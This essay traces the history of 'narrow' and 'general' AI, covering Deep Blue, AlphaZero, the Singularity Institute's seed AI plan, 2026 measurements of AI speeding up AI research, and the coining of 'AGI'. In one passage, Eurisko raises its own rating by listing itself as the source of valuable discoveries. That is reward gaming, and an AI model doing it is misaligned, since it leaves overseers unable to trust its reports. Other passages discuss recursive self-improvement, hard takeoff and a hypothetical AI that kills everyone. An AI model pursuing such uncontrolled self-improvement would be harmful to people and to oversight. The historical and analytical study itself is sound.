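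Deep Blue would have failed much easier tests of transfer than passing the salt. The moves of the chess pieces were built into its chips, so even draughts, which is played on the same board, would have needed new hardware and a new evaluation function. Its search methods, minimax and alpha-beta pruning, do work for draughts and many other two-player games, and Hoekenga traces nearly all computer game-players back to the ideas in Shannon's 1950 article. But people had to adapt the methods to each game by supplying the rules and the scoring, just as they had to supply the General Problem Solver with its objects and operations.

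Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the first book with that title, object that a chess program operates under very predictable conditions. They quote a treatise on robotics that defines intelligence as "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions", such as those facing a nurse who starts a night shift and cannot list everything that might happen before morning. Chess is predictable even though it has 10¹²⁰ possible games, according to Hsu and colleagues, because there are only a few kinds of piece and the program can list every legal move and calculate exactly what position each will lead to.

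Goertzel and Pennachin concede that predictability is relative. To a creature used to living in interstellar space and inside stars, our surroundings might seem as predictable as chess seems to us. The difference between chess and everyday life is therefore one of degree, but it is still very large. It matters for minimax, which cannot start until somebody has specified the possible moves and a way to score the results.

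In an interview for a podcast by the chip maker Intel, Voss said that the field had turned from its founders' goal to taking one problem that seems to require intelligence and working out how to automate it, and he called Deep Blue a very good example. According to notes by the consultancy Earley on another interview, he concluded that the intelligence in such a system belongs to the programmer, not the machine.

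Voss's point works better as a claim about who did the learning. Nobody on IBM's team could play chess as well as Deep Blue, so its strength cannot simply have been theirs. In his chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, he writes that a system is generally intelligent because it can acquire and improve knowledge and skills, not because it has a lot of them. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996. In the months before the rematch, the engineers learned how to make it play better by studying what had gone wrong and changing the machine.

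Voss also thought that Deep Blue's narrowness helped it win. He argued that, other things being equal, it would not have beaten a world champion if its designers had also made it able to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. Generality reduces efficiency, so a machine built for a single task can beat people at it while being far less capable than they are overall. A series of such victories is therefore not necessarily progress towards true AI.

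Goertzel and Pennachin also think that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into a complete mind. They therefore only partly accept the assumption, common in work on narrow AI, that solving small problems separately will contribute a lot to solving the whole. Chess is a fairly good example. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004) attributed five decades of progress in chess programs mostly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation, not to any real improvement in what might be called AI. Hsu and colleagues had been more hopeful, expecting related techniques to help design networks, model chemicals and perhaps analyse language, but these useful results would still be narrow programs.

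### Who first said "narrow AI"

The complaint that every machine must be limited to one job is older than the term "narrow AI", and Turing was already answering it in 1950. McDermott used the word "narrow" to describe Deep Blue in 1997. Kurzweil wrote of "narrow AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and some later papers credit him with the term.

Kurzweil may not have been the first to use the phrase "narrow AI". Goertzel and Pennachin introduce it on the opening page of their book, as "what might be called 'narrow AI'", and cite nobody. Their book came out two years after Kurzweil's, but they say it had been three years in the making, and one chapter has a postscript dated July 2002. They could easily have been using the phrase before 2005, although a book published in 2007 cannot prove it. More than one person may have coined it independently, since "narrow" was already a common criticism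 of these programs.

### The AI effect

Defenders of AI research complained that once a program can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is now known as the AI effect. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist, used the chess match as his main example in *Happy Deep Blue Day* (2006). He wrote that researchers joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented", and that the effect leads people to see AI as a science that keeps vanishing.

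In 1990, when Kasparov was still comfortably ahead of chess machines, Hsu and colleagues noted that many people expected a successful one to prove either that a machine can model thinking or that chess does not involve thinking. Anyone willing to fall back on the second view could never lose the argument, because they could conclude from each new success by a machine that the activity did not require thought.

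McDermott accepted one objection to Deep Blue but rejected another. Many commentators said that the machine had no intelligence because it did not understand chess positions and only searched through millions of them "blindly". McDermott called this a fallacy. He argued that any proper explanation of intelligence would consist of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as each neuron in a brain does nothing clever. A truly intelligent computer would therefore look just as blind from the inside.

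McDermott asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 remembered ones. We call the grandmaster insightful because the right comparison simply comes to mind. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it go through all 10,000 and would call it mechanical. People can't tell how they recognise spoken words either, so it shows very little that a grandmaster doesn't feel any searching. McDermott thought that grandmasters probably do not search as Deep Blue did, but that whatever they do would look equally blind if written as a program.

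The objection about blind search is therefore a clear case of the AI effect, because it would disqualify any machine whose workings people understood. John McCarthy, who led the Dartmouth proposal, made a milder version of it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page quotes him as saying that chess programs use only limited intellectual mechanisms compared with people, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". McCarthy was disappointed because he wanted chess to do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics, and people can build a winning chess program without learning much about thinking. That is a fair criticism of chess as a research tool, but it doesn't settle whether the program is intelligent.

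The objection about narrowness is stronger. It applies however the machine works. Turing's imitation game tested for breadth in 1950, and the General Problem Solver aimed for it in 1958, so critics did not invent the objection after the match to explain away the result. A machine could also meet the demand for breadth, at least in principle, and everyone could check whether it had.

People had wanted machines with broad intelligence all along, and they used chess as a test because skill at chess seemed to go with broad intelligence in humans. Hofstadter had said that a chess champion would have general intelligence, and he turned out to be wrong. Some people dropped the test only after a machine had passed it, but their goal had not changed. They dropped it because it had failed to measure what it was supposed to measure.

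The AI effect can still return under the narrow/general distinction, because nobody has said how broad an intelligence must be to count as general. Goertzel and Pennachin admit that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term" and that human intelligence is not all that general. Most people, for example, are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. If humans are specialised to some extent, a critic can always call a machine with a thousand skills narrow by pointing to one it lacks. Earley's notes on Voss class even GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, with Deep Blue as a narrow system whose intelligence lies with its makers, although GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions on many subjects without a separate program for each. The only reliable way to prevent this is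 to state the required breadth in advance and keep to it.

### AlphaZero, a general method that produces specialists

In December 2017, DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, announced AlphaZero, a program that made the distinction harder to apply. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game and a way to represent the board and moves, but no opening book, human games or list of what makes a position good. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published the full results in *Science* a year later.

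AlphaZero replaces the handmade evaluation function with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical weights the training process adjusts. The network takes in a position and gives out two things, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training is a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network's probabilities to concentrate on the promising lines.
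2. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have suggested by itself.
3. After the game, the training process adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
4. The program plays another game with the improved network, which makes the next search better too.

AlphaZero's first training games were random. After nine hours and about 44 million games of chess, running on thousands of Google's AI chips, it played a thousand games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, less than a three-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, so fast search hardware can't explain its strength the way it partly explains Deep Blue's.

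Voss's objection to Deep Blue is much weaker when applied to AlphaZero. The programmers did not put any chess strategy into AlphaZero, and it learned by itself which positions were good. It did in hours what Deep Blue's team had needed years to do by hand. If the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, AlphaZero had some of that ability, which Deep Blue lacked entirely.

But the objection about transfer still applies. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights each time. The finished chess network could not play Go, and having learned chess did not help the program learn shogi, even though the two games are related and share many ideas. A person who took up shogi after years of chess would already know not to leave the king exposed. Goertzel and Pennachin expected a general system to get better at solving new kinds of problem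 as it gained experience. Voss required learning to be cumulative, but AlphaZero's learning accumulated only within each type of game.

The name AlphaZero can therefore refer to either the trained chess player, which was as narrow as Deep Blue, or the training method, which was considerably broader. DeepMind could apply the method to a new game by changing the rules and the representation of the board. But it needed a perfect simulation of the game, a definite result at the end, and tens of millions of attempts. Chess, shogi and Go provide all of these, and the same features led Goertzel and Pennachin to call a chess program's world predictable. No such simulator exists for running a hospital ward, and a hospital cannot let a beginner learn through 44 million attempts. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, removed part of this limit by learning to predict the consequences of its moves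 instead of using the rules to plan. It mastered the same three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games, but it still needed a new network for each.

A person uses the same brain to learn a game, play it, remember it and apply parts of it elsewhere. AlphaZero learned through its training method, and its skill was stored in a network that learned nothing more once training ended. Large language models differ from AlphaZero in that a single trained network can do many kinds of task, so their arrival made the argument over how much breadth is enough for true AI much more pressing.

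## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a self-improving mind, 1999 to 2005

Yudkowsky started planning the movement's attempt at true AI in 1999. He wanted programmers to build a mind that was less intelligent than a person's but could improve its own design, and then to let it make itself more intelligent. The Singularity Institute opened in 2000 to carry out this plan. It produced a theory of general intelligence but did not build a working mind.

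### A deadline set by nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for finishing the project and wrote that 2005 would be better. He based these deadlines on his fear that nanotechnology would lead to a war that might kill everyone, and didn't think either date was the most likely one.

He estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. By these estimates, AI would come ten years after nanotechnology, which he considered too late. He thought people could speed up AI research enough to close that gap, but could not bring mind copying forward by thirty years.

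Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how nanotechnology would lead to war, or what stages it would go through first. He had given it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and he later moved his estimate earlier. Nobody had built the self-copying molecular machines he feared by December 2026. But while he believed in the deadline, it governed his other choices, and he wrote that people could not risk being picky about what kind of singularity they got.

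### Tools for programmers first

Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he planned to start an industry. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, and companies would build products on it. He did not want to promise artificial experts, because AI companies had already attracted investors with that promise and broken it. The first product would help programmers find bugs and manage large programs. He compared a programmer to a blind painter, because people have a visual cortex but no part of the brain specialised for code. Companies would pay for an AI that had such a part, a "codic cortex", and a program that understood other programs might eventually understand itself.

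Yudkowsky also worked on a new programming language, Flare. A Flare program, its data and the record of what it was doing would all be in XML, a text format in which every item has a label and anyone can add more. For example, a programmer could attach a note that a delivery charge must never be negative, and an AI could use the note to look for ways the program might break that rule. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware".

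The AI itself, Aicore, would consist of modules that each dealt with one subject. Yudkowsky wanted every module to have four abilities, which are easy to see in a module for a company's cash flow:

- **Represent:** it has data structures for payments, dates and balances.
- **Notice:** it detects simple facts, such as two identical payments on the same day.
- **Understand:** it connects facts with causes and goals. The second payment is probably a mistake, and it will leave too little money for wages.
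- **Invent:** it starts from a goal, such as never running out of cash, and designs a payment schedule that meets it.

Programmers would write most of this by hand at first. Later versions would learn to link the modules themselves and to translate their own code into faster code. They would finally provide the raw material for Elisson, the self-improving mind. Yudkowsky guessed that it would take four years to attract a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else. He conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt slightly unrealistic. He estimated the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years.

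### What Eurisko did

Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a self-improving AI, or of any AI. Lenat developed it at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s as the successor to AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. AM relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat supplied, and it ran out of discoveries when they stopped being useful. Lenat wanted Eurisko to find new heuristics as well.

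Eurisko could do this because it stored heuristics in the same format as everything else. Each was a record with labelled slots for when to apply it, what to do and how well it had worked so far. A rule for changing concepts could therefore also change rules. The program worked in a loop:

1. It used its heuristics to propose a new concept or design.
2. It tested the proposal, for example in a simulation.
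3. It gave credit to the heuristics behind proposals that did well.
4. It applied heuristics to the heuristics themselves, which produced narrower, broader or otherwise altered versions, and then started again.

Yudkowsky's example of a small change of this kind is to replace "Investigate extreme cases" with "Investigate cases close to extremes".

Eurisko's best-known success was in the science-fiction war game Traveller. In 1981 Lenat entered a tournament in which players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under long, complicated rules. Eurisko fought simulated battles overnight, and Lenat reviewed the results each morning and steered it away from dead ends. It settled on a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships. Experienced players thought the fleet looked absurd, but it beat them all. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with another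 strange fleet. He also used the program to design computer chips.

It is hard to tell how much of this was the program's work. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the winning fleet. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) conceded that the results of AM and Eurisko were controversial and that Lenat might have exaggerated them a little. Lenat also reported that one heuristic gained a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries. Because Eurisko judged improvements by these ratings, it ranked a useless rule among its best.

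### The seed AI loop

Yudkowsky invented the term "seed AI" for a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall design. In a message of November 1999, Yudkowsky described how such a program would reach superhuman intelligence. The process has four steps:

1. Programmers build an AI that is less intelligent than a person but has a working model of itself.
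2. The AI finds a change that would make it more intelligent, and rewrites itself.
3. The new version uses its extra intelligence to find changes that the old version could not have found.
4. This continues until the AI reaches the limits of its hardware, or until it is intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology, with which it could build whatever it needed.

A seed AI begins below the human level, whereas the machine in Good's argument is already better than every human designer when the process begins. At first, a seed AI cannot do anything its programmers couldn't do. It only has to find an improvement that makes it better at finding the next one.

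Many kinds of self-modification don't lead to further improvement. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, can compile itself. If it is good at making programs fast, it becomes faster, but it still translates every program exactly as before, so compiling itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky expected later versions of Aicore to have a similar problem, because they would be highly optimised but would not have new ideas. He thought the process of self-improvement could not start without some creativity.

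He also expected a seed AI that came near human intelligence to surpass it quickly. He reasoned that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability rises sharply around the human level. Neanderthals had no computers to program, so the comparison is not evidence of how steep the rise is.

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) divided the work into three stages. First the programmers would aim for general intelligence, while the AI modified itself without understanding what it was doing. Next the AI would use its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. Finally it would raise its skills to the human level and beyond, by which time the programmers' job would be more like teaching. He reserved "hard takeoff" for self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI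 is well past human intelligence.

In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that building general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort, making it self-improving 10 per cent, and making it friendly to humans the other 10. By that estimate, the self-improvement that defined seed AI was a small part of the job, and most of the effort would go to the problem AI researchers had been working on since Dartmouth.

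### Five levels and a triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky addressed that problem in *Levels of Organization*, which he wrote for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin eventually published in 2007. He held that intelligence evolved because it lets an organism model, predict and manipulate reality, and he derived four tests of increasing difficulty for a mental model. For example, if a woman is running a bath, her model of it passes the sensory test if it matches what she sees, and the predictive test if she can use it to predict that the bath will overflow in five minutes. It passes the decisive test if she can use it to choose whether to turn off the tap. It passes the manipulative test if she can use it to work backwards from the depth and temperature she wants to how she should set each tap.

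A chess program can pass at least the first three tests for chess positions, so they do not measure breadth. Yudkowsky expected breadth to come from the way the parts of a mind fit together. He described five levels, each built on the one below, and introduced them by asking readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He himself saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and estimated that the image took less than a second to form. All five levels have a part in thinking about such a bulb:

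1. **Code.** In an AI this level is the source code and data structures, and in a person it is the neurons. Nothing here has anything in particular to do with light bulbs.
2. **Sensory modalities.** Vision handles edges, surfaces, shading and depth, and people use the same machinery to imagine things. Programmers can build this level by hand. It contains no knowledge of light bulbs either.
3. **Concepts.** The mind has abstracted "light bulb" from the bulbs it has met, and "triangular" from many different objects. A concept is a stored pattern that can recognise things and can also change a mental image.
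4. **Thoughts.** "Triangular light bulb" applies one concept to the other. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so the mind replaces the triangle with a pyramid. A glass pyramid would have edges sharp enough to cut someone, so it rounds them off.
5. **Deliberation.** A series of thoughts serves a goal. A designer who wants a bulb that won't roll off a table might picture the pyramid, see that it would stay put, wonder how it would fit into a lamp, and try another shape.

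Yudkowsky offered the light bulb only as an illustration, since people cannot observe most of these steps in themselves.

He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level without the levels beneath it. He compared it to a team that wants a machine to add but doesn't know how addition works, so it enters the facts one by one, such as "two and two make four" and "twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven". For numbers of 32 binary digits, the table would need 2³² × 2³² entries, or about eighteen billion billion. A processor adds without a table by working on the digits, one level below the numbers. Similarly, an AI that could picture a journey could see from the picture that anyone who has travelled from A to B and then from B to C has travelled from A to C, without needing a stored rule.

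Yudkowsky considered the second-worst mistake to be failing to distinguish what programmers can build in from what a mind has to learn. Evolution gave people the visual machinery to see butterflies, but they learn what butterflies are by seeing them. An AI given a ready-made concept of a butterfly would lack the associations and memories that come with learning it, and might be unable to change the concept.

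### Physics envy and the lowered standard

Yudkowsky blamed these mistakes on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle underlies all of intelligence. Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding such principles, but AI researchers already know the bottom layer of their machines, ones and zeroes, and this helps them about as much as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms helps someone build one. In his account, AI projects had repeatedly chosen a single property of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it. When it didn't, researchers discarded the idea as a failed theory instead of keeping it as a useful part. He thought this was why almost nobody had reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics, not even Lenat in his next project.

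He believed that intelligence comes from many specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body, which can't function at all without a heart. He pointed out that evolution can't easily assemble such a system from traits that vary independently. If an eye needed five separate genes and each occurred in 20 per cent of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex machinery is therefore nearly the same in everyone, and the machinery that separates a human from an amoeba matters much more to an AI designer than whatever makes one human slightly cleverer than another.

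He distinguished between generic and general methods. A neural network is generic because people can train it on any problem that is not too hard for the available computing power, but the trained network may still do only one thing. A general intelligence applies everything it has learned to a new problem. "Genericity is not the same as generality", he wrote, and he considered neural networks useful tools for the early stages of a mind but no substitute for one. His distinction also applies to programs like AlphaZero, which came fifteen years later.

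Yudkowsky also accused AI researchers of a "bait-and-switch". People ordinarily took "intelligent AI" to mean something they would recognise as a person, he argued, but some researchers had redefined the term while presenting designs that left out most of what a human mind does and put nothing in its place. He accepted that an AI could reach intelligence by unhuman means, but objected to lowering the standard for the result. The complaint resembles the one critics made about Deep Blue and has the same weakness, because the standard "recognisable as a person" leaves unclear how much a machine must be able to do.

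### What the institute built

The institute gave up most of *The Plan to Singularity* almost at once. In a note he added after July 2000, Yudkowsky called much of the document obsolete. He now thought he understood seed AI well enough for a small private team to build one, so the institute might not need an AI industry, and it no longer planned to develop the AI as open-source software. He kept the old strategy in reserve in case the problem proved harder than expected.

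The institute launched the Flare programming language as an open-source project in July 2001. That August, Yudkowsky told readers that the milestones for seed AI had nothing to do with the language. The institute shelved the project within about a year of its launch.

The milestones show how far the institute was from its goal. The first was for the parts of the AI to work separately. The second was a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and adjust the machinery until it appeared, without writing code specifically for it. Next, they would write a concept of "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again from experience. A much harder milestone was for the AI to form the concept of "number" by itself. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn noughts and crosses at some point during this work. Heuristics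 that improved other heuristics, as in Eurisko, would run in the background throughout.

The institute never produced a seed AI. According to an old entry on the subject in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, no seed AI was known to exist, and the institute was one of several organisations trying to build one. An editor later marked the entry as out of date because it still described the institute as pursuing that goal.

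### The turn to Friendly AI

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was certainly not worried about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. His plan included some precautions in the AI's goals, but they came late in the schedule. In *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, he made safety his main subject. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that, once advanced enough to make plans in the real world, benefits people and does not harm them, however much further it advances. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because a self-improving AI would outgrow both. He also thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

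In one of Yudkowsky's examples, which became standard in the field, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole Solar System into a computer to do so, killing everyone. Yudkowsky had a sceptic raise the example, and replied that everyone in the audience can tell that this is unfriendly, using complicated standards in their heads. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood these standards, they might not have to choose between a powerful AI and a safe one. Ideally, the AI would do the friendly thing even if every one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was. However, an AI might understand human standards perfectly and still not care about them, so the programmers would also have to make it act on them.

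Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff would probably come in the third stage, but he could not rule out the first or second. He believed he knew how to cause one, but he did not know how little work it would take, so he could never be sure that an unfinished AI was harmless. The programmers therefore had to solve the friendliness problem before they got close to general intelligence. This conflicted with the project's 2010 deadline, because hurrying made them more likely to build something dangerous.

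Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to think that friendliness was far more than a tenth of the job, and the institute turned from designing an AI to studying how anyone could make one safe. It eventually called for a halt to building superhuman AI. By about 2006 Yudkowsky no longer considered the five-level theory useful for building an AI from scratch, although he still thought it was a decent hypothesis about how human general intelligence evolved.

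### How the theory compares with what worked

The first systems that could do many kinds of mental work were large neural networks. Developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Large language models come quite close to the approach he rejected. The programs that train them are short compared with what the networks learn, and much of the progress has come from more computing power and data.

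A trained network contains billions of numerical weights, and researchers have found a great deal of specialised machinery in them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It represented the numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometry, rather than looking up answers in a table. Yudkowsky thought addition required very much this kind of process, one level below the numbers, but the network had learned it without anyone designing it. His claim that minds need complicated machinery has held up better than his claim that programmers have to work out what the machinery is.

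The distinction between generic and general also needs a correction, because a generic method can produce a fairly general system if the training problem is broad enough. AlphaZero's generic method produced specialists because each network had only one game to learn. Text covers far more subjects, so a network that predicts it well has to learn something about law, cookery and chemistry. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to problems that the available computing power could handle, and in 2002 computers were far too weak to train such a network.

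His argument about the senses fared worse. He held that concepts are built from sensory experience, and that without it a symbol is as empty as "G8733", the label that stood in for "hamburger" in his glossary. Language models receive words as similarly arbitrary numbers, and the early ones had no senses at all, yet they learned that people eat hamburgers and sit on chairs, and many less obvious things. The older programs contained perhaps a few dozen facts about a hamburger, whereas a large collection of text mentions hamburgers in millions of different situations, which seems to be enough to learn most of what people say about them. Developers have since added images and sound, which helps, but the five-level theory put the senses before concepts.

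### AI that speeds up AI research

The LessWrong entry warned that self-improvement might be much harder for neural networks than for an AI built for the purpose. A large language model can read the software that trained it, but its abilities are in its weights, which neither the model nor anyone else can read like source code. So far, AI systems have contributed to self-improvement less directly, by helping researchers build the next system.

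The most detailed outside evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to help from AI.

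The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

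Two weeks later, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's AI agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI in a day. OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

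These systems differ from the seed AI of 1999 in several ways:

| | Seed AI as Yudkowsky planned it | AI research at these companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the work | One program | Many AI agents, with the researchers who direct them |
| What they change | The program's own code and design | Training software, data and experiments |
| Where the next version comes from | The program rewrites itself | The company trains a new network |
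| Who chooses the direction | The program, once it is intelligent enough | Mostly people |

The last difference may matter most. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. The company regards this weakness as the gap between present AI and a system that could design its own successor.

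Some smaller experiments are closer to the original loop. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on using self-improvement to make AI safer, describes AIDE², a system that rewrites AI research agents. When it accepts a rewrite, it edits that new version in the next round. Such agents are ordinary programs built around a language model, so an AI can read and change their source code as Yudkowsky intended. But most of their ability comes from the language model, and rewriting the program does not change the model's weights.

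Yudkowsky's business plan proved more accurate than his design. He expected AI to make money first as a programming tool, and to become better at improving AI because it was good at source code. He also imagined a stage at which most programming would consist of telling an AI in ordinary language what to do. Companies now sell AI as much the same kind of tool, and its skill with code is a large part of why it helps their researchers.

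Whether this will become an intelligence explosion is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI helps with research, that better AI helps more, and that the research can keep improving AI without people. METR's findings are strong evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second, but they do not establish the third, since people still direct the research.

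*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes that AI self-improvement amplifies itself if an improvement raises the productivity of later research by more than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Suppose one improvement makes research 10 per cent more productive. If the next improvement of the same size takes 8 per cent more work, progress speeds up, and if it takes 12 per cent more, progress slows down. This condition is close to the number *k* in Yudkowsky's account of the intelligence explosion, but it allows for increasing difficulty. Under it, the transition depends on the balance between the two effects, whereas Yudkowsky had expected the transition when AI reached human intelligence. According to the paper, existing evaluations do not yet measure how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of later research.

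Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed it. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

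*From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents this compounding as less certain. It says weak loops of this kind are arguably already running, but could fade if people cannot test new systems fast enough or if the resources needed to sustain the loops grow too quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. After that, AI companies will still need more and better chips, and AI cannot speed up building a chip factory as much as it can speed up writing code.

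## How real AI was renamed artificial general intelligence, 1997 to 2008

While the Singularity Institute was designing its self-improving mind, other researchers who wanted to build real AI were looking for a better name for it. In about 2002 they chose "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which became the title of a book in 2007. A writer on arms control had already used the phrase, but the researchers don't seem to have known this.

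### Gubrud's automated war machine

The earliest known use of the phrase is in a conference paper from November 1997. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warned that nanotechnology could start an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, thought that AI could do the same even if nanotechnology never worked. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that:

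- match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed;
- can acquire general knowledge and reason with it;
- can do the work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

He added that they need not imitate the brain or be conscious.

Gubrud needed the word "general" because his argument depended on replacing workers and soldiers entirely. He thought that people, not materials or technology, limited how much a country could produce and how hard it could fight. They get tired, make mistakes, and sometimes resist being sent to war. Earlier machines made workers and soldiers more productive but still needed them. A machine that could replace the human brain in all of these jobs would remove the limit, and a factory could make copies that didn't each need twenty years of education.

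Yudkowsky and Gubrud both feared a war fought with nanotechnology, but they disagreed about whether AI should arrive first. Yudkowsky wanted it to, so that a superintelligence could prevent the war. Gubrud thought the worst case might be for nanotechnology to arrive with or after advanced AI, because the AI would speed up the design of weapons. If nanotechnology came earlier, he thought, the world might have time to understand it. He recommended arms-control agreements with intrusive inspections and, eventually, a single international security system.

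### From "Real AI" to AGI

The people who popularized the name arrived at it differently. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), several AI researchers had independently decided by 2001 that it was time to return to the field's original goal, and agreed to write a book together. In 2002 three of them, Goertzel, Legg and Voss, coined "artificial general intelligence" for its title. Goertzel credits Legg with suggesting it.

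The new name replaced the old one gradually. When Voss (2002) published his chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence*, online that August, the forthcoming book was called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. It came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Gubrud had used the phrase first, but Goertzel and Pennachin's book made it the name of a field. They probably arrived at it independently, since they wrote in the preface that this body of work "has not been given a name before" and did not cite Gubrud in their introduction.

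"Real AI" had implied that other researchers were working on fake AI. The word "general" was more tactful, which the field needed, and it specified what other programs lacked. Goertzel and Pennachin complained that many researchers treated AGI like a perpetual motion machine. They replied that physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, but no known science rules out AGI, which made it "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard put AGI five to ten years away, and the most pessimistic put it centuries away.

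Their preface loosely describes an AGI system as one that solves many kinds of problem, learns to solve new ones, controls itself and has a reasonable degree of self-understanding. The introduction adds that such a system has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". This description requires much more than Gubrud did, and it fits badly with the editors' later statement that intelligence is about "what, not how". Their stricter definitions leave out worries and feelings.

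### Why the goal was not a human-level machine

While Goertzel and Pennachin were editing the book, other researchers had begun to hold small workshops on "human-level intelligence". The two editors welcomed the workshops but disliked the phrase. People are much better at some kinds of task than at others, and a machine built on different principles would have different strengths and weaknesses, so the editors found it very hard to say what "human-level" would mean for such a machine.

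Suppose a program proves theorems better than any mathematician, plans deliveries about as well as an ordinary dispatcher, and understands jokes like a four-year-old. Its overall level is superhuman if we judge it by its best ability, but that of a small child if we judge it by its worst. Taking an average would require somebody to decide how much each ability counts. This problem rarely arises when we compare people, because nearly all adults can do roughly the same basic things.

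The editors had a related objection to the Turing test, that a machine could have general intelligence and still fail. They did consider passing sufficient to show general intelligence, because they saw intelligence as a matter of behaviour and thought a program that can converse like a human deserves the same credit as a human. They acknowledged that some theorists, such as Searle, disagreed that passing was sufficient.

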